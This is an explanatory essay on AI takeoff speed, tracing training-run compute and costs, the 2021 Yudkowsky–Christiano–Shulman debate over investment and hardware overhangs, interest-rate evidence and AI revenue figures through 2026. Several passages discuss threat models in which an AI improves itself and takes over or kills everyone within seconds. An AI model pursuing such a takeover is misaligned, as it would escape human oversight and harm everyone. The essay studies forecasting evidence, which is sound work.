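The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was out of date almost as soon as they gave it. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million to train, close to Jones's estimate, and Epoch AI put the cost of GPT-4 at $50 million, spent at some point in 2022, according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*. The cost of the largest run had risen about elevenfold in two years, or 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

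Compute gives a rough idea of what later runs cost. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* (2025) estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That would be 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest model so far, which means the largest model used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. At GPT-4's price per operation, that model would have cost $1 billion. Epoch AI also finds that the computing a dollar buys on the best chips doubles about every three years, which lowers the estimate to around $500 million.

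| Training run | Operations | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | $4.6 million |
| PaLM, a Google model (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | no estimate |
| GPT-4 (trained in 2022) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 64 | $50 million |
| Largest run by 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 1,300 | $500 million to $1 billion (calculated) |

By 2025, about five years after GPT-3, developers had increased training compute a thousandfold, or a little over fourfold a year. The cost of a training run had grown by a factor of roughly 110 to 220, or 2.6-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and would have had to grow another five to nine times to reach a thousand times GPT-3's cost. The cost figures are rough, because the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 may price chips differently and the 2025 estimate is an extrapolation. The runs behind the models of 2026 have probably cost more.

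Spending rose gradually. It took around five years to increase a hundredfold, which Jones had expected to happen within months. Developers also stayed below the pace allowed by Christiano's halving rule, under which spending can double every six months, and they trained models of intermediate size. PaLM appeared about two years after GPT-3 and used eight times as much compute, which roughly matches Jones's revised forecast of a tenfold increase. GPT-4 then used eight times as much compute as PaLM.

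Cotra's forecast was too high at first and then close. GPT-3 cost less than a quarter of her figure for 2020, and GPT-4 cost less in 2022 than she had expected a run to cost in 2021. She thought unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones, which could account for the difference, but outsiders could not check this. In 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025. The upper end of the calculated range for 2025 reaches her original forecast, and the range includes the $650 million that Hadshar chose as a compromise in 2023.

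### Why the overhang of 2020 was not a late one

The gap in 2020 between the compute developers used and the compute they could afford would have been a late overhang only if the affordable amount had been enough to build transformative AI. A thousand times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If that had been enough, a company that believed Jones could have gone most of the way from GPT-3 to transformative AI in a single project, limited mainly by the supply of chips. Developers passed that amount by 2025 without transforming the economy, so the overhang was early, at least for the methods they used.

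Cotra's estimates had made this likely but not certain. According to Epoch AI's summary, her lowest estimate was based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32, about 10²⁷ operations. That is only three times what Jones's largest model would require. But Cotra raised the median for this comparison to 10²⁸ and gave the comparison a weight of just 5 percent. Her next lowest estimate, for models that learn from short tasks, was around 10³² operations, some 300,000 times what Jones's largest model would require.

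One reason for doubting the lowest estimate was a version of the investment argument. Epoch AI notes that the estimate conflicts with the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that investors don't leave large and obvious profits unclaimed. If so little computation were enough, someone should already have built a transformative system, or come close. But the events of 2020 weaken that inference. If Branwen was right about Google, wealthy companies can leave a working method underfunded for a year or two because they don't believe in it, so the absence of a much larger system is weak evidence of what such a system could do.

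The rise in spending after 2020 prevented a late overhang only because transformative AI was still far enough away. At the rates developers achieved, a thousandfold increase in spending takes between six and seven years. If investors ignored a method until five years before it became transformative, spending could still jump about three- to ninefold at the end, compared with several hundredfold if they ignored it until the final year.

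## 2021: Yudkowsky's objections to the value and capital premises

If rich companies could leave a working method underfunded in 2020, they might do the same with whatever method leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky argued in September 2021 that technology often develops this way. He commented on Christiano's 2018 essay as he read it, then argued with Christiano in a chat channel over several days, with Cotra joining in. Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2010 paper on hardware overhangs, took Christiano's side on most points in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from the same month.

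Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought this could happen even if weaker AI had some value. He denied only that weaker AI had to earn enough money, early enough, to attract heavy investment in the technology that would prove decisive.

### Regulation and the value of weaker AI

Yudkowsky thought governments and large organizations already turn down most improvements that would be useful. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs vaccines faster saves almost no time. He made a similar argument about houses, airplanes and medical technology. He thought regulation blocks small improvements, and an inventor needs something on the scale of Bitcoin, which spread before regulators could stop it. A company close to building a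 decisive AI might be able to build a true self-driving car, but he expected the world to end a few years before regulators approved it.

Christiano replied that he expected the growth to come from elsewhere, including factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment, power lines, and computers and everything else that goes into a data center. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making computing hardware and building data centers, and he wanted to know whether that industry would grow explosively, even if housing and healthcare lagged behind.

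He also expected developers to use AI mainly to improve hardware and software. Regulation is least relevant to this part of his reply, because a company that speeds up its own research has no customers to protect and no product to get approved. He thought hardware and software would make up 10 to 20 percent of GDP by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky granted that if AI did much of the work throughout chip manufacturing, it would contribute more to a takeoff than he usually imagined.

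Shulman went through the US economy by sector and found large openings that regulation doesn't block:

| Sector | Rough size or value at stake | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions of dollars | run robotic factories, which are already legal |
| Finance | over $1 trillion | sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels | around $1 trillion | take orders and track inventory |
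| Software | close to $500 billion | write code, with almost no regulation |
| Driving | hundreds of billions | replace drivers once accident rates are humanlike |
| Warehouses | hundreds of billions | move and sort goods |

Shulman noted that even in law and medicine, a licensed professional could pass on the machine's advice. He thought AI that could do all this would more than double GDP. He also thought human-level AGI would probably lead to an intelligence explosion within a year, but he expected systems with weaker reasoning and far more experience than people to create a great deal of value before then.

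Yudkowsky thought this was a list of optimistic possibilities that made no allowance for disasters. He imagined someone in early 2020 using the same reasoning to predict that at least one country would let companies build vaccine factories long before the vaccines were approved. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of sectors, and that past growth figures already include a normal rate of blunders. He thought AI would still be enormous if it fell short of its potential by as much as earlier technologies did.

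Much of this dispute is about GDP, which matters for slow takeoff as Christiano defines it. The value premise requires less GDP growth, because investors respond to profits, and a product that earns $100 billion a year adds only about 0.1 percent to a world output of roughly $100 trillion. Yudkowsky could imagine much better coding assistants within ten years, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He also cited Bitcoin mining as a case where people spent huge amounts on electricity and chips because regulators had failed to prevent the profits. If he was right about regulation, his objection weakens the case for slow takeoff more than it weakens the spending conclusion.

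His stronger objection to the value premise is that a system can contain most of the technology of a later one and have almost none of its effect. He pointed out that nobody ran a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin, and that no earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. A slightly worse AI will exist before the decisive one, but its results may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up.

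In response, Christiano proposed measuring the approach of runaway self-improvement by how long an AI system would take to improve itself to an overwhelming level without human help. He guessed that this time was halving every year. If so, a system that needs a month would arrive about five years before one that needs a day, and would already have set off the takeoff. Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the measurement starts. Early systems would never reach that level, however long they ran. Yudkowsky expected the first system that could reach it to do so quickly, while Christiano expected it to be slow and to leave years of warning. Neither had data on this, because no system in 2021 could improve itself in that way.

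### How much money Christiano expected

Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computing hardware research. (Ten minutes earlier he had guessed $1 billion for the technologies relevant to AGI.) He expected these sums to grow to trillions. Most of the money would come from investors hoping for future profits, but he thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions as well. Technology companies could raise AI revenue to a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting research they were already paying for.

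In a later session, Christiano said $100 billion was only a slightly high estimate for the cost of a single model. He suggested about $10 trillion for the whole effort of making transformative AI, including chip factories and data centers. Yudkowsky had mentioned that number first, but Christiano said he often had a figure of that size in mind.

With trillions already invested, a newcomer couldn't pull far ahead by outspending everyone. Christiano also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. That tenfold jump would count against him even though the spending conclusion allows it.

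He also described how late spending could make a takeoff faster. If self-improving AI resembled Go, the work might grow within a few years from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion, and progress would speed up just as AI was starting to take over. He thought a lower total cost for the effort made a fast takeoff significantly more likely.

Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if developers invested more in AGI than a leading chip factory costs. He thought an outside observer should begin to lean slightly toward Christiano's view once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence would favor Christiano by perhaps 20 to 1. The two struggled to find anything to bet on because they agreed on so much about the near future, but spending was one of the few quantities on which their expectations clearly differed.

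### A decisive system at the edge of the field

Yudkowsky thought that even trillions of dollars of investment would not settle the matter, because the money might go to the wrong kind of AI. The decisive system could be an odd prototype outside mainstream AI work. Even if a trillion dollars were going into AI as a whole, someone might then spend $1 billion on computing power for the approach that works before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

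Yudkowsky's examples came from fields with plenty of money. People were spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers flew, and on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear reactor. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo with a medium-sized team and Google's chips. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could discover but few have. Yudkowsky read Christiano's argument as requiring that no secrets remain about how to build AGI. Every powerful organization would have to know which research will be profitable and start on it as soon as it is.

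Christiano doubted that anyone could separate AGI technology from the rest of AI in this way. He argued that a component that helps with general problem solving should also help with the things people already use machine learning for, and that AGI technology surely includes AI that does AI research. He expected individual projects to make sudden gains from clever tricks all the time, but he expected this to be rare for the best systems, because their developers have already found the easy improvements. In his view, inventions start small and turn into industries as they become important, and deep learning was already an industry with an increasingly predictable path.

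Yudkowsky conceded that the first route to AGI might be one that earlier investors had already made profitable, and might even be in the middle of an investment boom, but he asked how Christiano could be confident of this in advance. He added that heavy investment doesn't always keep competitors level. The chip manufacturer TSMC was ahead of its rivals at the time, although they were also investing billions.

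### AlphaGo as a case of sudden spending

AlphaGo beat the professional Go player Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had surprised people who expect smooth progress. Christiano attributed its success to DeepMind's sudden spending on a neglected problem. Zen, one of the main earlier programs, was mostly the work of one programmer.

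Christiano tried to estimate how far DeepMind had departed from the trend. Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, and programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play, so it was close to the trend. The large break came with a later program, which gained about eight more stones. Christiano called it AlphaZero, but the paper he cited describes AlphaGo Zero.

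He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

| | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Earlier rate of progress | about 200 Elo a year |
| AlphaZero's lead over a 2012 program | about 3,200 Elo |
| Time needed at the earlier rate | 16 years |
| Time it actually took | 5 years |
| Lead over the trend | 11 years |

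At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to seven to nine years, and finally to ten. The revisions favored Yudkowsky, and Christiano acknowledged that ten years was much more than five.

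Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit with hindsight, because they made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. Yudkowsky also didn't recall anyone in the field announcing, a year ahead, that programs were about to beat the champions. Shulman did bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee, partly because he had noticed how much more DeepMind was spending than earlier developers. But he already knew the result of the match against Fan, so his bet shows that the spending explanation was useful shortly before the event, not that anyone could have used it in 2012.

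It is still uncertain how much of the jump was due to money. Christiano attributed about three of the seven to ten stones above the trend to computing power and the rest to better methods, presumably developed with help from the larger team. But he said he didn't know in much detail what had happened.

Between the first AlphaGo and its successor, DeepMind made about nine years of Go progress in two years. If money was the main cause, this is what a late overhang would look like. AlphaGo is then good evidence that sudden spending can produce sudden progress, but it does not support Christiano's other prediction, that investors will spend on AGI early.

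### The Manhattan Project and the size of a field

Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case that Christiano found plausible as a model for AI. In such a case, somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He thought it was no coincidence that the country that built the bomb was nearly outspending the rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35 percent of global munitions spending and that the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending.

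Shulman accepted that nuclear weapons were an exceptionally abrupt advance, even among the sudden jumps that AI Impacts had looked for in the history of technology. He noted that other powers could have invested more in them, but that the United States had more to spend and could afford to fund many projects at once. He and Christiano both thought the first bombs were less of a jump in military power per dollar than they seem, because the large gains came later. Shulman dated those gains to the hydrogen bomb and the decade that followed.

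The correction supports Yudkowsky's position more than Christiano's. Governments were spending on munitions at wartime levels, about as much as any field can attract, yet the project that mattered most received around one dollar in 50. The US government could have expanded that project tenfold by moving money from other weapons, without raising the total. A single project can therefore have plenty of room to grow even when heavy spending limits how much the field as a whole can grow.

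### Where to draw the boundary

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed this problem into a general objection after reading the debate. She summarized Christiano's model as the claim that progress is jumpy in fields where few people work and smooth in crowded ones. She objected that the model's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary around a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but the broader field of flight already included balloons and airships. If a small group builds transformative AI with some new Technology X, a defender of the model could say afterwards that the jump fit the model because few people had been working on Technology X, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

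Spending figures depend in the same way on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on AI, of which $100 million goes to Technology X. If they move a tenth of their budget to X, spending on X rises a thousandfold while total AI spending stays the same. The conclusion about spending then holds for AI as a whole but not for X, the project that matters.

Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention to it until it has overtaken the old one, but in a large field, people start investing in it well before that, at a significant fraction of the older technology's budget. He mentioned solar power, digital computers, early automobiles and deep learning. An observer can therefore, he argued, track both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He thought AI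 might well look fairly different within 20 years, but that such a change was unlikely within five.

This answer is better than redrawing the boundary because evidence could show that it's wrong. If it's right, investors would have raised Technology X's budget from $100 million to many billions before it overtook the mainstream. But early investors would have to recognize X while it was still inferior, and Google had failed to do that with large language models only a year earlier.

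Kosoy also argued that investors might have little time to notice Technology X, because the gap between an idea and a working product is smaller in software than in other fields, and a dangerous AI might not need to become a product at all. She added that people flock to a field when it offers many small, worthwhile improvements, so a crowd of researchers is evidence about the kind of progress happening now, but only weak evidence that no large discovery lies ahead.

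She found it plausible that money would pour into a small team once the team had shown something promising, though she said this wouldn't make transformative AI predictable long in advance. The rush of money might even cause the late jump in spending that the investment argument rules out. Investors who respond within weeks close a gap early if the promising result comes years before the transformation, but they cause a late jump if it comes a few months before. In this exchange, Christiano gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to the stranger world that Yudkowsky described.

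### Markets that reacted late

Yudkowsky compared the capital premise with financial markets, where investors have a strong incentive to act early. During the debate, share prices fell over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer that he had been reading about for several weeks. He said investors had been late to react to Covid and to the collapse of the mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis. Anyone can sell a share in seconds, but few organizations can build chips or train large models. If prices still swing late and wildly in markets with so many participants, he saw no reason to expect AI investment to come early and smoothly.

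Christiano noted that the US market had fallen only 1.5 percent over those days, after falling 2.5 percent in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that this was close to noise and said he meant the wider swings around Evergrande. Christiano answered more generally that people know how often markets jump and could discuss those figures directly. He offered to sell Yudkowsky options that paid out on sharp rises, at better than market prices.

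Investors were weeks late in reacting to Evergrande and Covid. In Christiano's 2018 argument that someone would have raised $X/2 for a weaker AGI, investors have six months, so they could be a few weeks late and still fund the earlier project. Mortgages are a more serious precedent because investors misjudged them for years. If they misjudged AI for that long, the largest budgets could fall far behind what developers could usefully spend.

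By 2021, investment in AI itself had a mixed record. Shulman pointed out that Nvidia's share price had risen more than 50-fold since 2014, and that the company was worth more than twice as much as Intel. Only very fast further growth could justify that price, though it was still well below what investors would pay if they expected a singularity. Investors had evidently noticed AI years before it transformed anything. But Shulman also described the failure to scale neural networks as far as companies could afford as one of the normal blunders of the previous decade. He expected spending on large models to keep rising, but more slowly than when they cost under $1 million.

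Yudkowsky also asked how Nvidia could sell its chips at ten times what they cost to make, as Christiano believed it did, if competitors respond to profits so reliably. Christiano said Nvidia's lead had never been worth much because the company used to sell few chips for anything but games, and predicted that competition would erode it. He had expected Google to challenge Nvidia more aggressively and admitted he had been wrong. Over the previous year he had also moved most of his Nvidia investment to other semiconductor companies, which rose 50 percent while Nvidia rose 70 percent.

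### The evidence from interest rates

In 2023, *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, tested investors' foresight more broadly. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis.) It looked for signs in bond prices that investors expected transformative AI, using long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save today. People who expect to be dead have even less. In both cases there is less money available to lend, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to get it. AI that makes everyone rich and AI that kills everyone should therefore both raise real rates, and they should do so as soon as investors see it coming. The standard formula is:

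r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including for their chance of dying), g is the growth rate they expect, and θ measures how strongly they prefer even spending over time. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent.

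Since nobody is certain, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise growth rises to 30 percent a year. Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8 percent. Different forecasts raise it by different amounts:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
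|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45 percent by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13 |

The actual US rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and had been below zero that March. In the data Chow and colleagues examined, real rates had never gone above 5 percent. They concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low probability of arriving within ten years, and that it was also unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years unless investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who realized it could profit by betting that rates would rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was available in US government bonds alone.

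The test is better at ruling out confident short forecasts than moderate ones. A 10 percent chance by 2043 would add half a point to rates, which is easy to miss when they had just risen two points in a year. The authors thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more plausible causes of that rise than AI. Their model gives too high a rate even without AI. They also acknowledged that comparing prices with a theory tests both the theory and the investors, so low rates could mean that the formula is wrong.

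Several objections concern the formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less in the future. If it means new goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for aging, people may want to save for them, and rates could fall. The benefits might also go to a small minority, while everyone else keeps saving as before. Chow and colleagues answered that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the minority would strongly influence rates.

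Extinction risk is harder to price than growth. One commenter doubted that people who fear the end of the world borrow and spend. A sensible person might instead save for the futures in which humanity survives, just as a card player in a losing position plays as if the right card might still come. Chow and colleagues had only indirect evidence that fear of extinction reduces saving. For example, people in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives, but nobody has measured how interest rates respond to a risk of extinction.

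In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI kills everyone overnight, so people who bet on rising interest rates never collect. Investors who foresee this have little reason to make the bet that would correct the price. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this problem but noted that it arises only if takeoff is very sudden and other investors fail to see it coming. Someone who expected to die could still gain by borrowing at low rates and spending the money now.

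Other work makes the low rates look like stronger evidence. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect their share of future AI labor to depend on their wealth, so they compete to accumulate it before that labor arrives. One-year interest rates in that model rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition, and they rise well before any breakthrough. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests also looking at share prices, which should rise for companies that own AGI and fall for companies it can replace. Chow and colleagues put little trust in share prices, because a high price can reflect hopes of good outcomes but not fears of extinction, and because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future dividends. They consider even Nvidia's rise weak evidence of when investors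 expected transformative AI.

In November 2023 they turned the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which has some new evidence and the same basic argument. In a later interview, Halperin said long-term real rates were still not particularly high.

What low interest rates imply for the capital premise depends on whether investors in 2022 were right that transformative AI was decades away. If they were right, they had no reason to act on it yet, and the rates don't show how they will behave when it gets close. If they were wrong, most of the world's capital belonged to people who couldn't see it coming, which contradicts what Christiano expected in 2018. Christiano seems to have thought they were wrong. According to Chow and colleagues, he had written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

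But the capital premise doesn't require bondholders to foresee anything. Technology companies can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI because they expect to sell more software in three years, and low interest rates make the data centers cheaper to finance. The people who fund AI developers are also a small part of the market for government debt, of which private investors held about $17 trillion. Bond prices could therefore show that most investors didn't expect a transformation while a minority was already paying for the computing power to bring it about.

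## 2023: AI revenue as evidence between slow and fast takeoff

In a short 2023 LessWrong post, Christiano proposed using AI revenue to decide between slow and fast takeoff. Unlike interest rates, which reflect what investors expect from AI, revenue reflects what customers already pay for it. He wrote that nearly everyone in the debate agreed growth would eventually be explosive, so the open question was how much impact AI would have before then. General AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point in a slow takeoff, but less in a fast one. Christiano complained that people who expected a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, never acknowledged rising revenue as evidence against their view.

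They had given no figure, so he supposed that AI's yearly impact before a fast takeoff could end up anywhere between $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might produce, and $10 trillion, just short of what the slow view predicts. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold range was equally likely.

### How the test works

There are six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion, and revenue of $1 billion uses up two of them. If the fast view is right, there was a one in three chance that takeoff would have come by that point, and a two in three chance of reaching $1 billion without it. If the slow view is right, AI was practically certain to reach $1 billion, because it has to pass that level on the way to tens of trillions. The observation is therefore 3/2 times as likely on the slow view. For yearly revenue of R dollars:

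share of the range used = (log₁₀ R − 7) ÷ 6

factor favoring slow takeoff = 1 ÷ (1 − share used)

| AI revenue per year | Share of the range used | Factor favoring slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 |
| $10 trillion | all of it | no limit |

The factor multiplies the odds a person gave slow takeoff before looking at revenue. Someone who started at 50 percent should move to 60 percent once revenue reaches $1 billion and to 75 percent at $100 billion. Someone who started at 10 percent should reach only 25 percent at $100 billion.

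Until a takeoff happens, the test can only favor the slow view. Christiano thought this was unavoidable. If Alice expects the world to end on a certain date and Bob expects it to end at a random time before then, every uneventful day is evidence against Bob's view. Another participant pointed out that uneventful days also support the view that AGI is impossible. Revenue of $100 billion is as consistent with an AI industry that levels off at $200 billion and never transforms anything as it is with a slow takeoff.

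### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, replied that his view makes no prediction about this revenue. He thought AGI did not exist yet and didn't consider language models an early form of it, so he saw their revenue as a fact about a different kind of software. (Yudkowsky could give the same answer, since he suggested in 2021 that the decisive system might come from the edge of the field.) Byrnes compared testing his view against revenue to deriving the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the law of conservation of energy. The law doesn't imply any half-life, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a prediction that all values from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe are equally likely.

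Christiano answered that any claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about weaker AI. If systems short of AGI transform the world first, takeoff is slow, whatever AGI does afterwards. Byrnes therefore had to believe that such systems would earn less than roughly $10 trillion a year. Christiano allowed that Byrnes might put all his probability on revenue between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case revenue below $1 trillion would prove nothing, but he wanted to know what principle made $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. He thought the most realistic version of the view was that AGI would come so soon that weaker systems would have no time to grow.

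Byrnes suggested instead that language models might come to matter as much as the internet or the automobile and then stop improving. He put the internet's impact above $10 trillion. Christiano doubted that, but was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion. This change gives the range seven tenfold steps instead of six, so revenue of $100 billion favors slow takeoff by a factor of 7/3 rather than 3.

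Byrnes also thought the first $1 billion had been too easy to predict. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. If everyone expected AI to earn at least $1 billion, the range should start there, and $100 billion favors slow takeoff by only a factor of two.

Christiano said it was not obvious in advance that a network trained to imitate people could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if large deep learning systems were going to be transformative. If they weren't, he gave such growth a 25 percent chance, which he considered generous. His own estimate of the chance that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation had risen from 25 to 50 percent, tripling the odds.

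Another participant thought this was too little evidence to complain about, since someone confident of fast takeoff could accept it and remain confident. Christiano replied that ten factors of two are enough to bring someone from 99.9 percent to 50 percent, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

Christiano and Byrnes ended their exchange without a figure for the plateau. Byrnes had thought a lot that week about where language models would level off, but he kept most of the details to himself. He expected the models mainly to assist skilled people rather than replace them, because of design limits he didn't want to discuss, and he said he could be totally wrong. He restated his view in 2025 in *Foom and Doom 1*, where he conceded that very profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that were possible years earlier, but gave some exceptions, such as wheels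 on suitcases.

If Byrnes is right, language model revenue is weak evidence for the value premise, which concerns whichever technology becomes transformative. The plateau he predicts is also hard to test because he puts no number on it, so it is compatible with any revenue seen so far.

### Revenue in 2026

Christiano guessed that general deep learning systems would earn around $1 billion in 2023 and thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two to three years, if not sooner. Revenue reached that level sooner and then rose much higher. Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person who put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion. OpenAI declined to comment on the figure.

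The newest figure for OpenAI's run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) is about $50 billion, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI had told investors the same number in September, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). For Anthropic, the best substitute for a run-rate figure is its quarterly revenue multiplied by four.

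| Company and date | Revenue at a yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | company figure, times four |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | unnamed source, times four |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $50 billion | company figure given to investors, according to the press |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | unnamed sources |
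| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | press report |

The $70 billion figure comes from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and is hard to reconcile with the others. A run rate of $70 billion means about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that much in September and $10 billion in the whole quarter, it would have earned $4.2 billion in July and August together, which is less per month than in the spring.

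In the third quarter, the two companies together earned $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion. That figure covers just over two thirds of Christiano's range and favors slow takeoff by a factor of 3. Using OpenAI's newer run rate raises the total to $118 billion and barely changes the factor.

Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so adding the two probably understates what customers pay. Both totals also leave out every other AI developer. Christiano had warned that revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions and suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic, which implies combined costs of roughly $150 billion a year and a factor of about 3.3.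 Errors of this size barely change the result because the test uses a logarithmic scale. Doubling revenue from $100 billion to $200 billion raises the factor only from 3 to 3.5.

OpenAI alone had probably passed Christiano's $10 billion forecast by the third quarter of 2025. Its annualized revenue was then about $14 billion, a little over a third of its level a year later. By 2026, the end of his forecast period, the two companies were earning more than ten times what he had predicted. Revenue had grown nearly fivefold a year since 2023, compared with two- to threefold in his forecast.

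Companies of this size rarely grow so fast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) reports that fast-growing software companies usually lose a third to a half of their growth rate each time revenue doubles. In 2025, OpenAI grew by 200 to 300 percent and Anthropic by around 800 percent. Growth may be slowing. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. OpenAI's run rate didn't rise in October and November, and its quarterly results were almost 20 percent below its projections. Still, growing 47 percent a quarter multiplies revenue more than fourfold in a year. Reaching $1 trillion, where the factor rises to 6, would take another ninefold increase.

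Christiano cared about AI revenue as a sign of how much human work AI can do. Revenue from business customers, which OpenAI says is most of its total, is better evidence of this than revenue from advertising in ChatGPT, a business the company expected in August to bring in $1 billion a year. OpenAI also spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, so although its customers clearly value the product, they haven't shown that they would pay what it costs.

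### High revenue in an untransformed world

By 2025, language models could achieve gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the economy looked much as it had before. One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought this should surprise Christiano more than Yudkowsky, because in 2021 Christiano had expected AI revenue in the trillions. Investment and share prices had since soared, but mostly on speculation, and models kept passing harder tests before they had broad economic effects. The participant argued that it had become more plausible that superintelligence would arrive in a world very similar to the present one.

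Yudkowsky had also won a bet with Christiano about the mathematics olympiad. Christiano had apparently said in 2021 that losing it might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. The rise in AI revenue from $1 billion to $100 billion since 2023 doubles the odds of slow takeoff. If both rough numbers are right, the olympiad result is slightly stronger evidence for fast takeoff than the revenue growth is for slow takeoff.

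In a later discussion, another participant objected that the economic effects weren't so small, since AI company revenue was already around 0.4 percent of US GDP and had been tripling every year. Christiano seemed to have expected revenue to pass $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. The participant doubted that, but thought it would probably pass $1 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, $1 trillion is much closer to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's, though a takeoff at that level is fast by Christiano's own test.

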